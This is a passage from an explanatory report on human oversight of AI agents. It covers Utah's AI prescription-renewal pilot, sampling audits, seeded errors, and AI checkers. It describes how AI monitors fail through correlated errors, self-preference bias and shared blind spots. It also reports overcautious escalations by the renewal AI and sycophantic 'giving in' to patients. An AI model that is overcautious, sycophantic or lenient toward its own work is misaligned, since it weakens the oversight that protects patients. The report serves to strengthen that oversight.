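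The mathematics is sound, but growth of 30 per cent a year for ten years would multiply the load almost fourteenfold, and a clinic's patients will not need fourteen times as many prescriptions. The clinic's review load may rise quickly while the agent takes over work that clinicians used to do, then level off. Money-laundering alerts could grow for longer, because a bank that can investigate alerts cheaply may set its monitoring software to flag more transactions. In Naito's simulations, institutions whose volume grows by at most 5 per cent a year do not need such limits.

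*Flow-by-Flow* also applies only where anyone can submit work, as in patent offices, courts and scientific journals. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as in the previous month, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Naito excludes diagnosis by a fixed medical staff, because the hospital controls its caseload. A law firm can likewise decide how many briefs to produce, while the court that receives them has much less control over the number. But the software company controlled its own staff and still produced more than its reviewers could check. The ability to limit volume protects review only if managers use it, and managers with output targets have a reason not to.

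Review capacity is also not always this limited. If an agent takes over existing work, some of the people who did that work can become reviewers. In McKinsey's illustration of opening a bank account, the total cost per customer falls from $50–150 to $10–30, even with two to four teams of people overseeing the agents. If those figures are realistic, a bank could pay for considerably more review and still save money.

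The claim that overload weakens review has better support. Naito cites research on American patent examiners, who had less time for each application after they were promoted. They then searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. The examiners were not reviewing AI output, and the finding shows a decline in quality rather than a point at which review stops working. In the table above, investigators who hurry still catch half the errors.

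*The Supervision Paradox* adds that reviewers who read AI text all day may come to see its style as normal and stop noticing subtle errors, even when they are paying attention. This is plausible, but the paper bases the claim on general theories of the brain and does not track any reviewers over time.

Better agents could also offset higher volume. If the bank's agent cut its error rate from 2 to 0.4 per cent, 1,000 cases would contain four errors before anyone checked them, as many as would get past a full staff properly checking the worse agent's output. But a lower error rate isn't always enough. In Naito's example, AI triples the number of applications and better screening halves the error rate, so harmful approvals still rise by half.

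### Ways to close the gap

An organisation can review less of an agent's output by choosing cases by risk, sampling, or having a second AI system check the output first. It can also change how much the agent produces, how many people review, or how long each review takes. Most proposals of this kind have not been tested with people who supervise agents.

#### Slowing the agent

If the bank limited its agent to 350 cases a day, the investigators could check them all, and 1.4 errors would get through. People would have to investigate the other 650 alerts from scratch or leave them waiting. Slowing the agent therefore works best when its work is optional, such as suggesting improvements to old contracts. A simple way to do this would be to have the agent stop drafting whenever a set number of cases are waiting for review.

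Naito proposes daily limits on cases, but neither paper tests them on agents. Patent offices provide some related evidence. After the European Patent Office raised its fees for additional claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims, according to a study that Naito cites. But where offices charge for claims and hardly at all for length, applications have grown longer for two decades. A limit on the number of cases could similarly encourage longer ones. Pull requests at the software company grew longer even without a limit, from a median of 35 lines to 61. Limiting the total review time that the agent's work requires would be safer.

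#### Adding reviewers

Properly checking all 1,000 cases a day would take 15 investigators, each busy 95 per cent of the time. If each of the ten new investigators costs 100,000 dollars a year and works 250 days, the bank would spend an extra million dollars a year. Compared with checking a random 350 cases a day, this would stop about 2,600 more errors a year, at about 385 dollars each. Compared with checking the riskiest 350, it would stop only 800 more, at 1,250 dollars each. If a wrong closure costs 20,000 dollars, the extra staff would be worth the money in either case.

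This assumes that new investigators are as good as the existing ones. In the mammography experiment described earlier, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, so ten recruits may add much less protection than experienced investigators working the same hours. The software company increased its number of reviewers by half but could not keep up with three times the volume.

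#### Limiting each reviewer's load

Limiting each investigator to 70 cases a day would allow the full six minutes per case. It would also reveal a shortage of investigators, because cases above the limit would build up in a queue instead of being approved in a hurry. Someone would have to decide in advance how to handle that queue, or managers would be tempted to raise the limit whenever the queue got long.

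Federal rules for American laboratories offer a precedent for a daily limit. One person may examine at most 100 slides of cells by eye in 24 hours, and must take at least eight hours to examine that many. The minimum time matters because an investigator could otherwise rush through 70 cases in a morning. Naito suggests setting the limit from an organisation's own records, by plotting reviewers' errors against their daily workload and staying below the point where errors start to rise. The patent research supports giving reviewers more time, but it did not test a daily limit.

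Mitchell and colleagues worry about "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop paying attention to them. They propose rotating reviewers and training them to recognise signs of fatigue. These precautions are sensible, but they come from research on attention and automation, not from trials with people supervising agents.

#### Grouping similar cases

An investigator who checks 30 cash-deposit alerts in a row has to recall the relevant rules only once, and an unusual case may stand out from the others. If grouping similar alerts reduced the average check from six minutes to four, the five investigators could handle 525 cases a day. Grouping could also expose shared mistakes. When an investigator finds that the agent misread one type of bank statement, they already have the other cases that rely on that type in front of them.

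Grouping cases for reading can lead reviewers to approve them in bulk, as ProPublica described at Cigna. Naito proposes banning batch approval. A bank could still group alerts on the screen while requiring a separate decision on each. None of the studies discussed here measured whether grouping saves time or whether the repetition makes reviewers less attentive, so a bank should compare speed and detection rates with and without grouping before adopting it.

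#### Making outputs quicker to check

Of these responses, researchers have tested only this one directly on people checking an agent's work, and the gain was small. In the web-browsing study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, the new interface cut the average time to catch an error by about 15 per cent, a difference that could have been due to chance, and it did not make people better at finding errors. If the investigators saved the same share of time, a six-minute check would take 5.1 minutes and they could handle about 410 cases a day.

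To check all 1,000 without losing accuracy, they would need to finish each one in 2.1 minutes. That may be realistic where software can do much of the checking, such as comparing a payment with an invoice. Reid and colleagues point out that programs can often verify code and quickly reveal its errors, whereas a qualified practitioner must assess legal work. A firm whose agent drafts legal arguments should therefore not count on faster checking to offset a threefold increase in output.

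## Sampling audits and the gradual removal of human review

An organisation that cannot check all of an agent's work may adopt *staged autonomy*, which means reducing human review in steps as evidence of the agent's reliability accumulates. The last step is usually a *sampling audit*, in which people check a chosen fraction of the outputs, usually after they have taken effect, to estimate the error rate. Utah has a plan of this kind for prescription renewals, with numbers specific enough to calculate how much evidence of reliability each step can provide.

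### Utah's prescription pilot

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew some prescriptions through an AI system run by the telehealth company Doctronic. Normally only licensed professionals may authorise a renewal, but a state programme suspends certain rules so that companies can test AI. The terms of Doctronic's test are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. The published text is still headed "draft", although the parties signed it in October 2025.

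Patients prove their identity and upload a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. The system compares the prescription with Surescripts, a national pharmacy database, and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and blood tests. If the answers fit its clinical guidelines, it sends the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it refers the request to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician. The system covers about 190 medicines. It is not allowed to renew controlled drugs, start a treatment or change a dose.

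Under the agreement, physicians review less as more patients use the service:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month, afterwards |

The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) describes the same sequence. Other accounts differ. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians check only 10 per cent of cases in phase two. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary by the law firm Dinsmore, applies the figure of 250 to each class of drug.

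If the count were 250 patients for each class of medicine, physicians would read at least 2,250 renewals before any went out unread, because the list covers at least nine classes. A count of 250 for the whole list averages little more than one patient per medicine. A few common drugs probably account for most requests, so physicians might finish phase one without seeing any renewals for many of the others.

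The state's letter says Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" in phase one before phase two begins. The agreement lists what the company will measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark for any of these measures.

### The first results and the dispute over the pilot

In May, Utah published results from the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and escalated the other 28 per cent. The reviewing physician agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, about the rest. A second physician then reviewed those cases. Fierce Healthcare reports that either the first or the second reviewer found the renewal appropriate in 97 per cent of cases.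 Physicians considered 31 per cent of the escalations overly cautious, but the state welcomed that caution in a new system.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, so the company was in effect assessing its own work. The 97 per cent figure is also biased upwards. The second physician saw only renewals that the first had questioned, so a second opinion could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If second physicians had also read the renewals that the first approved, and had questioned 9 per cent of them, both would have approved only about 83 per cent of all renewals.

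The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides prepared for the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This is a fair comparison, because doctors disagree about renewals. But the physicians judged each case on the information that the AI had gathered, so they could all be missing the same fact. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what a pharmacy database may leave out, including recent laboratory results, new diagnoses and a note that another doctor has stopped the drug. Two physicians could easily agree on a renewal without knowing that the patient's kidneys are failing.

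The memorandum says the list of medicines excludes drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) points out that the list nevertheless includes levothyroxine, a thyroid drug that needs blood tests for safe use. The office recommended that Doctronic urge, but not require, patients to share their medical records or take a free telehealth appointment. It also wanted to remove flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list and to require extra questions and regular physician visits for patients on blood thinners.

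Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) had already gone further, recommending in a letter of 20 April that the state suspend the pilot immediately. They said the board had learned of the agreement only once the system was live, and argued that every renewal needs a fresh clinical assessment because patients may otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused the next day, mainly because a physician was still reviewing every renewal before it went out.

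That was a good answer in April, but it will no longer apply when phase two begins. The American College of Physicians has urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals unless independently validated evidence shows they are safe. This condition seems reasonable, because phase two removes the protection the state relied on.

About seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in phase one, according to Fierce Healthcare. By then the state had started an independent review and formed a working group with the board. Doctronic received 2,317 requests between January and September, and the AI completed fewer than 600, according to Nonalgorithmic, which cites an October investigation by the Utah broadcaster KUER. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the company's results for the state. The reviewed renewals include 13 with safety concerns in which both physicians disagreed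 with the AI.

Thirteen renewals with safety concerns would be about 2 per cent of 600, and a higher percentage if the clinicians have reviewed fewer. A safety concern does not mean that a patient was injured, and physicians may have stopped some of these renewals before they reached a pharmacy. Still, the figure is hard to reconcile with a simple claim of 97 per cent agreement, and it supports the decision to have outsiders look at the cases. The agreement's original 12 months ended in October, but it allows one extension of up to a year, and the service was still running in November.

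### What a clean record can show

Suppose the physicians in phase one find no serious errors in 250 cases. The true rate of serious errors could still be well above zero. If that rate is *p*, and cases are independent, the chance of seeing no serious errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The *95 per cent upper bound* is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. At any higher rate, there would be a more than 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one serious error. For small rates the bound is close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

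The last column below applies each bound to a service that handles 200 renewals a day, or 6,000 a month:

| Cases without a serious error | 95% upper bound | Serious errors a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | about 71 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | about 14 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | less than 1 |

A phase one with no serious errors would therefore rule out a system that makes them in several per cent of its renewals, but it would provide little evidence about rare harms. If an agent seriously harms one patient in 10,000, there is an 88 per cent chance that phases one and two together will contain no such case. Ruling out that rate would take about 30,000 cases without serious harm. At the pilot's pace of fewer than 600 completed renewals in nine months, that would take more than 37 years.

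Phase two is also a riskier way to get evidence. The bound falls from 1.2 to 0.24 per cent because 1,000 more patients receive renewals that no physician has read in advance. If physicians read those renewals before they went out, they would get the same evidence with less risk. Patients would wait longer, but physicians would spend no more time, because the plan already has them read every renewal.

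These bounds assume that the physicians notice every serious error. If they catch only 70 per cent, 1,250 cases with no serious error found give an upper bound of about 0.34 per cent on the serious error rate. Patient reports are even weaker evidence. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* states that after about three months neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, but a patient who slowly develops kidney trouble may not connect it with a prescription renewal.

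Newer pilots in Utah have pass marks, but small samples weaken those too. One pilot tests Nolla Health's app, which prescribes creams and gels for acne. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that physicians will review the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance, the next 400 patients' afterwards, and then at least 10 per cent a month. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that, to move to the next phase, the app must agree with physicians in at least 95 per cent of cases and catch every "hard stop", meaning a patient who does not qualify for the drug.

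Requiring zero missed hard stops is less strict than it sounds, because only patients who have a hard stop test the app. If ten of the first 100 patients have one and the app catches all ten, the upper bound on its miss rate is still about 26 per cent. Nolla could estimate the miss rate more precisely by testing the app on several hundred invented patients who should not receive the drug.

A state need not wait for 30,000 clean cases before it reduces review. The Utah memorandum notes that busy clinics often approve renewals with little individual attention, and that going without medicine also harms patients. The AI's error rate should be compared with that of ordinary renewals, which nobody in the pilot has measured. Rare harms matter most for drugs such as blood thinners, so it makes sense for physicians to keep reviewing those renewals long after they have stopped reviewing renewals of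 antihistamines.

### When the count starts again

A record of 1,250 clean cases applies only to the version of the system and the group of patients it came from. If the company installs a new language model, rewrites the system's instructions or connects the system to a different database, the error rate may change, and the old cases no longer set a bound on it.

Small adjustments can matter too. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more medications in response to the overcautious escalations. If it did this perfectly, about 9 per cent of all requests would move from a physician to automatic approval, where they would make up roughly one in nine of the AI's approvals. The earlier version would have escalated all of these requests, so its record on easier cases would be weak evidence of how well the AI handles them.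 Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law professor quoted by TechTarget, warns of "scope creep", in which vendors significantly change a tool after adoption without facing the same scrutiny again.

Changes in the patients can have the same effect. In its memorandum, the state acknowledges an unknown self-selection bias, meaning that people who choose an AI service may differ from those who don't. The first 250 users may be younger, healthier or better at answering questions than later users. New medicines, such as the injectable diabetes drugs that Doctronic hopes to add, also need their own record.

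Restarting human review from the beginning after every update would make frequent improvements impossible. It takes less work to run the new version on stored cases and have physicians compare its decisions with the old ones. If the two versions differ in 40 of 5,000 cases, the physicians can read all 40. This comparison will not reveal mistakes that both versions make, and stored answers cannot show how patients would respond to new questions. When the model changes or a new class of drug is added, a new period of physician review before decisions are issued is safer.

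### Choosing what to audit

The simplest audit is a random sample, in which every output has the same chance of selection. The sample's error rate is an unbiased estimate of the error rate across all outputs. Its precision depends almost entirely on the number of cases sampled, not the percentage. This is a weakness of Utah's plan for phase three, which sets a percentage but no minimum number of cases. At the pilot's recent pace, 5 to 10 per cent would be only three to seven renewals a month. At 6,000 renewals a month, it would be 300 to 600, and a sample with no errors would give an upper bound on the error rate of 1 to 0.5 per cent. Setting a minimum number of cases as well as a percentage would solve the problem.

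Random samples spend most of the reviewers' time on safe cases. A risk-weighted sample takes more from the dangerous ones and corrects for this afterwards. Suppose that 600 of a month's 6,000 renewals are for high-risk drugs, and physicians check 150 of those and 150 of the other 5,400:

| | Renewals | Checked | Errors found | Estimated errors in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk drugs | 600 | 150 | 6 | 24 |
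| Other drugs | 5,400 | 150 | 1 | 36 |
| Total | 6,000 | 300 | 7 | 60 |

The estimated error rate is 60 in 6,000, or 1 per cent. Dividing the 7 errors by the 300 checked renewals would give 2.3 per cent, which is too high because the sample over-represents high-risk drugs. The estimate is very uncertain because 36 of the 60 errors are extrapolated from a single error found among the other drugs. An auditor who checked even fewer renewals for those other drugs would learn almost nothing about most of the agent's work, despite learning a lot about blood thinners.

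Every output needs some chance of being audited, including those with the lowest risk scores, because confident errors are among them. The auditor should draw the sample after the agent has acted, so that neither the agent nor its developer can treat audited cases differently. The audit should also include some escalated cases, since an agent can look very accurate by sending every difficult case to a physician.

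However good the sample, an audit after the fact mostly measures harm instead of preventing it. If an agent repeats a mistake in 60 renewals a month, as in the earlier example, an audit of 10 per cent will find about six of them, but by then the pharmacy may have dispensed all 60. The audit helps those patients only if the clinic then searches for every similar renewal and calls the people affected, and it helps future patients if the clinic fixes the cause. Auditing weekly instead of monthly would cut the number of patients affected before the first check from 60 to about 14.

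A 10 per cent audit will usually miss a mistake that occurs only once or twice a month. Sampling therefore suits frequent, modest errors much better than rare, catastrophic ones, for which a fixed rule or approval gate is a better safeguard.

### Recall and elusion in legal disclosure

Lawyers have used sampling to check automated work for well over a decade. In disclosure, which American lawyers call discovery, each side in a lawsuit must give the other the relevant documents it holds. A side may have millions of documents to search, so its lawyers label some of them and software uses the labels to predict which of the others are relevant. A federal judge in New York approved this method in 2012 in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*.

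The main measure is *recall*, the share of all relevant documents that the search found. Lawyers can badly misjudge it. *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) studied keyword searches of about 40,000 documents from a lawsuit over a train accident. The lawyers believed they had found at least three quarters of the relevant documents, but they had found about a fifth.

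To estimate recall, somebody has to look at what the software threw away. In an *elusion test*, lawyers read a random sample of the discarded documents and count the relevant ones. Suppose that the software selects 20,000 documents from a collection of 100,000, and lawyers confirm that 9,000 of those are relevant. They then read 1,500 of the 80,000 discarded documents and find 15 relevant ones. The elusion rate is 1 per cent, so the discarded pile contains about 800 relevant documents, and recall is

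9,000 / (9,000 + 800), or about 92 per cent.

Allowing for chance in the sample, recall is probably between 87 and 95 per cent.

Recall can be poor despite a low elusion rate when relevant documents are rare. If the lawyers had confirmed only 900 relevant documents instead of 9,000, the same 1 per cent elusion rate would mean that the search had missed nearly half of all relevant documents. The same applies when a bank re-tests closed alerts.

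Sampling has two advantages in disclosure that it lacks in prescription renewals. Lawyers can run the elusion test before they hand over any documents, so they can search again if the result is poor. They can also usually judge relevance by reading the document, whereas a physician may be unable to tell from a renewal that it was wrong. However, recall gives a routine invoice the same weight as the e-mail that decides the case, so a search with 92 per cent recall can still miss that e-mail. This weakness would matter more in medicine.

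### Measuring reviewers with seeded errors

Every audit depends on how well its reviewers catch errors. To measure their detection rate, an organization can place known wrong outputs, called *seeded errors*, in the review queue. A clinic might create a draft prescription renewal for an invented patient who takes two drugs that interact dangerously, and record whether the physician rejects it. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

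If physicians catch 28 of 40 seeded errors, their estimated detection rate is 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 55 to 82 per cent. If they caught the same share of 160 seeded errors, the interval would narrow to about 62 to 77 per cent.

The clinic can use the result to estimate how many errors its reviewers missed. If they found 14 real errors in a month and catch 70 per cent, there were probably about 20, of which they missed 6. Using the ends of the interval instead of 70 per cent gives a range of about 3 to 11 missed errors.

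Seeding errors to test reviewers works only if the seeded errors are about as hard to find as real ones. A physician can notice a dose ten times too high with little attention, but has to read carefully to notice one that is slightly too high for an elderly patient. Past errors are a good source of realistic examples, as long as the set also includes omissions, such as a missing kidney test. Seeding can't measure how well reviewers catch mistakes that nobody has thought of.

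People find rare targets less often than common ones, so seeding a queue with many errors will make reviewers look better than they normally are. Forty seeded errors among 6,000 renewals would add less than one error per hundred drafts, but if the agent is very accurate, even this could multiply the number of errors reviewers see. That may keep them more alert, but the measured detection rate then applies only while the seeding continues.

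The clinic's software must stop every draft with a planted error from reaching a pharmacy, even if the physician approves it. Reviewers should know that the queue contains planted errors, but not which drafts contain them, and should see afterwards which errors they missed. Managers who use the results mainly to punish reviewers will encourage them to reject anything unusual, which raises the detection rate but also causes many needless rejections.

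### Why agreement and override rates cannot replace seeding

Many organisations already record how often reviewers agree with an agent or override it, and these figures cost almost nothing to collect. Unfortunately, the same rate can come from very different situations. In each of these invented clinics, physicians review 1,000 renewals and agree with 91 per cent of them:

| | Clinic A | Clinic B | Clinic C |
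|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's errors | 90 | 200 | 10 |
| Errors the physicians catch | 90 | 80 | 5 |
| Correct renewals they reject | 0 | 10 | 85 |
| Total overrides | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Errors that get through | 0 | 120 | 5 |

Physicians at three hypothetical clinics could all agree with their AI agent 91 per cent of the time, the rate Utah's first reviewers reported. Clinic A has excellent physicians. Clinic B has a poor agent and physicians who miss most of its errors. Clinic C has a good agent and physicians whose rejections are mostly mistaken.

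Trends in the override rate are equally ambiguous. If the rate falls from 9 to 3 per cent, the agent may have improved or the physicians may have stopped reading. A physician who approves everything unread agrees with the agent 100 per cent of the time. Making agreement a condition for reducing review, as Nolla does with its 95 per cent pass mark, therefore rewards inattention, especially if the reviewers work for the company that wants less review.

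Agreement is more informative when physicians decide without seeing the AI's recommendation and have the patient's full record, which may contain facts that the agent never collected. This takes longer, so it suits a sample rather than every case. Disagreements are still worth reading individually. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic rated the risk in each of its early disagreements, and none of those it reported was worse than "minor-to-moderate". Such ratings don't cover errors that the physician approved.

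### Returning to full review

A plan to reduce human review in stages also needs conditions for restoring it. Utah's AI office can amend the pilot's safety plan or end the pilot at any time, but the agreement sets no error rate at which physicians would have to resume reviewing every renewal in advance. It is better to set such conditions before reducing review, because afterwards the company will have customers who expect instant renewals and may have fewer physicians available.

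Some events should lead the clinic to restore full review at once. It should do so after a serious error that a fixed rule should have blocked, such as a renewal for a controlled drug, because the control has failed. When a new model or a new class of drug is introduced, the clinic should restore full review for the cases affected. It should also restore full review if the detection rate falls below the level it assumed when it reduced review, because its earlier clean results would then be less reliable than it thought.

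For more ordinary errors, the clinic can set a limit on the number in each audit. Suppose that it checks 600 renewals a month and tolerates an error rate of 0.5 per cent, so it expects three errors. Chance will sometimes produce more. The table gives the probability that one month's audit restores full review under two possible limits:

| True error rate | Limit of 6 errors | Limit of 8 errors |
|---|---|---|
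| 0.5% (acceptable) | 8% | 1% |
| 1% (twice the acceptable rate) | 55% | 26% |

With a limit of eight, false alarms are rare, but an agent whose error rate has doubled will pass the audit in about three months out of four. A limit of six catches the problem sooner but causes roughly one false alarm a year. For medicines, the lower limit seems better, because an unnecessary month of full review does much less harm than several months of unnoticed errors. Adding up errors over several months would also help reveal a small but lasting rise.

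The clinic can restore review for just the renewals where the problem occurs. If the errors all involve blood thinners, physicians can read those renewals in advance while the agent continues to renew antihistamines. If nobody knows the cause, physicians should read every renewal in advance.

Full review also requires enough physicians. If a clinic can properly review only 2,000 of its 6,000 renewals a month, it should limit the agent to that number and send the other patients back to their usual doctors until the audit results improve.

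## Using a second AI system as the first reviewer

A clinic that can properly review only 2,000 of its 6,000 monthly renewals could have a second AI system examine all of them first. This *checker* might be another language model, a set of fixed tests, or both. It blocks some drafts, sends others to a physician and releases the rest. g-AMIE's second agent, which rewrote replies containing individual advice, was such a checker. This saves physicians a lot of reading, but drafts the checker wrongly releases reach the pharmacy unless somebody looks for them.

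### Outside facts and second opinions

Some checks compare an output with a fact outside the model. A clinic's software can look up two drugs in an interaction table, a law firm's can look up a case in a database, and a bank's can compare a payment with the account balance. *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025) gives the example of a checker that recalculates the totals in a budget report. Such checks can fail if the table is out of date or a language model copies the wrong drug name into the query, but a persuasive explanation from the agent cannot change the result of a lookup.

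In other checks, one model gives its opinion of another's work, for example on whether a customer's explanation for a cash deposit is plausible. Researchers call the reviewing model an *AI judge*. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026), which covers language models in finance, recommends using AI judges alongside fixed checks, but not as a source of truth. It seems sensible to run the lookups first, use the judge for questions that no lookup can answer, and never let the judge overrule a failed lookup.

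### The arithmetic of shared mistakes

Suppose a checker misses 20 per cent of errors and a physician misses 30 per cent. If both examine every draft, either can stop it, and their misses are independent, 6 per cent of errors (0.2 × 0.3) get past both.

The AI checker and the physician probably do not miss errors independently, because a misleading case can mislead both. If the checker misses 20 per cent of errors and the physician misses 30 per cent, independent misses would let 6 per cent through. But if the physician misses 60 per cent of the errors that the checker missed, 12 per cent get through. The physician's overall miss rate could still be 30 per cent, so a clinic that tested the two separately would not notice that twice as many errors were getting through.

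If the physician sees only the drafts that the checker flags, nobody sees the checker's misses. At least 20 per cent of errors then get through, however good the physician is. If the physician also wrongly approves 30 per cent of the flagged errors, another 24 per cent get through:

| Arrangement | Errors that get through |
|---|---|
| Physician reads everything, no checker | 30% |
| Both examine everything, independent misses | 6% |
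| Both examine everything, physician misses 60% of the checker's misses | 12% |
| Physician reads only flagged drafts and misses 30% of the errors in them | 44% |
| Physician reads only flagged drafts and misses 10% of the errors in them | 28% |

The last row allows for the possibility that a flag helps the physician find the problem. Without that help, patients are less safe with the checker than with a physician who reads every draft. But a clinic with too few physicians can't have every draft read. If its physicians read a random third of the drafts and nobody checks the rest, about 77 per cent of errors get through, so even the fourth arrangement would be a large improvement.

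### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how hundreds of models answered multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Mistakes were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even those from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models improve.

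The pattern seems to extend to law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. A firm that polls several models may therefore find that most of them agree on a wrong answer.

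These percentages are not miss rates. Suppose a checker works out each case itself and objects when its answer differs from the agent's. If it is wrong in half of the cases the agent gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer as the agent in 60 per cent of those, it misses 30 per cent of the agent's errors. Multiple-choice questions may also exaggerate the problem, because every model can pick the same plausible wrong option.

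Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested checking more directly in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*. They had models mark solutions to nine kinds of problem as correct or incorrect, and measured how much more accurate the accepted solutions were than all the solutions together. For example, if 90 per cent of an agent's outputs are right, and 95 per cent of those the checker accepts are right, the gain is five percentage points. Gains were largest when the checker and the solver came from different model families and smallest when a model checked its own work. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own family.

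Checking helped most on mathematical and logical tasks, so legal arguments may benefit less. The study used freely available models that are now old, so its results are better evidence for choosing a checker from a different model family than for how much a current checker would help.

A second AI system from a different provider may still make the same mistakes as the first. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by how well a compression program could shorten their answers together, a sign of shared patterns in the text. Even the pairs with the least in common agreed on wrong answers more often than chance would produce, though the excess was about half that of the pairs with the most in common. The association was fairly weak, so this method can help shortlist checkers but not certify them.

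Tieman and Markou also argue that diversity should cover a system's instructions, memory and tools as well as its model. A checker that relies on the same incomplete pharmacy database as a renewal agent will miss the same problems. Giving the checker the patient's full record may help more than giving it a different model.

### Whether models favour their own work

An AI judge may also be too lenient towards text it wrote, a tendency called *self-preference*. This is easiest to measure when a program can check the correct verdict. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models judge whether outputs met specific criteria, such as containing no commas. When an output failed a criterion, a judge could be more than 50 per cent more likely to pass it wrongly if the judge had written it. A vote among judges from five model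 families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

On a set of medical conversations, self-preference shifted scores by up to about 10 points out of 100. GPT-5 gave its own answers about 4 extra points, while the Llama models showed no strong preference for theirs. The medical figures are less certain because the reference for correct scoring was a majority vote of AI judges rather than of doctors. Criteria about emergency referrals were among the most vulnerable to the bias, which is worrying for a clinic that wants to know whether its agent should have sent a patient to hospital.

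Other studies have found that models do not always favour their own answers. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, found no systematic self-preference in three leading models on four medical tasks. *UDA* (2025) measured self-preference ranging from +90 to −38 per cent on one set of questions, where the negative values mean that some models underrated their own answers. Self-preference evidently depends on the model and the task, so an organisation has to test the pair it intends to use.

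### How well AI judges agree with professionals

#### Medicine

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies in which AI judges agreed with experts between 66 and 96 per cent of the time, with a median of 83 per cent. The choice of expert reference can affect the agreement rate as much as the choice of judge. In one study, a judge agreed with at least one expert in 83 per cent of cases but with the majority in only 51 per cent.

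Buckley and colleagues assembled 9,217 scores that physicians gave to answers on clinical cases. No model matched the physicians' agreement with each other on all five tasks. On questions about managing patients, physicians agreed with each other 95 per cent of the time, and the best model agreed with them 84 per cent of the time. On one set of diagnostic cases, Gemini gave the answers an average score of 74 per cent and Claude gave the same answers 57 per cent. A hospital could therefore make its agent look much better or worse by changing the model that scores it.

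The researchers further trained a smaller model on physicians' scores for between 2 and 46 cases per task, which raised its agreement with physicians by 4 to 15 percentage points. On three of the five tasks, it then agreed with physicians at least as closely as they agreed with each other. The model is small enough to run inside a hospital, so patient records can stay there.

AI judges may be too lenient about overconfident answers. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, deleted the second half of the last user message in 50 medical conversations and had four models reply. Four AI judges and two independent clinicians then assessed whether a sample of 50 replies responded appropriately to the missing information. The judges approved 66 to 84 per cent, one clinician 52 per cent and the other 70 per cent. The judges were clearly more lenient than the first clinician,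 but not clearly more lenient than the second. The sample was also small, and Afrasyab considered 14 of the 33 shortened conversations it drew on still answerable.

AI judges can agree closely with human reviewers and still all miss the same problem. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), two physicians and a panel of three AI judges classified 95 simulated emergency consultations with AI models. They agreed almost perfectly on whether the model had given in to the patient. But one physician decided that the model had avoided the issue in 5.3 per cent of conversations, and the other in 10.5 per cent. The panel never used that category, so its majority vote could not correct the omission.

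*PatientAgentBench* (2026) tested agents that deal with patients directly. A panel of AI judges scored within one point of clinicians in 93 per cent of cases for conversational quality but in 79 per cent for clinical safety, where agreement matters more. Clinicians scored within one point of each other in 63 to 93 per cent of cases, depending on what they were judging, so their own disagreement also limits how closely the AI panel can match them.

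#### Law and finance

The most favourable legal result comes from *LEXam* (2025), which used law exam answers. It compared a combination of AI judges with each of three legal experts in turn. For 34 to 37 of the 50 answers, the AI score was closer than that expert's score to the average of the other two experts' scores. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) found that strong models agreed well with Korean lawyers, but weaker open models did not.

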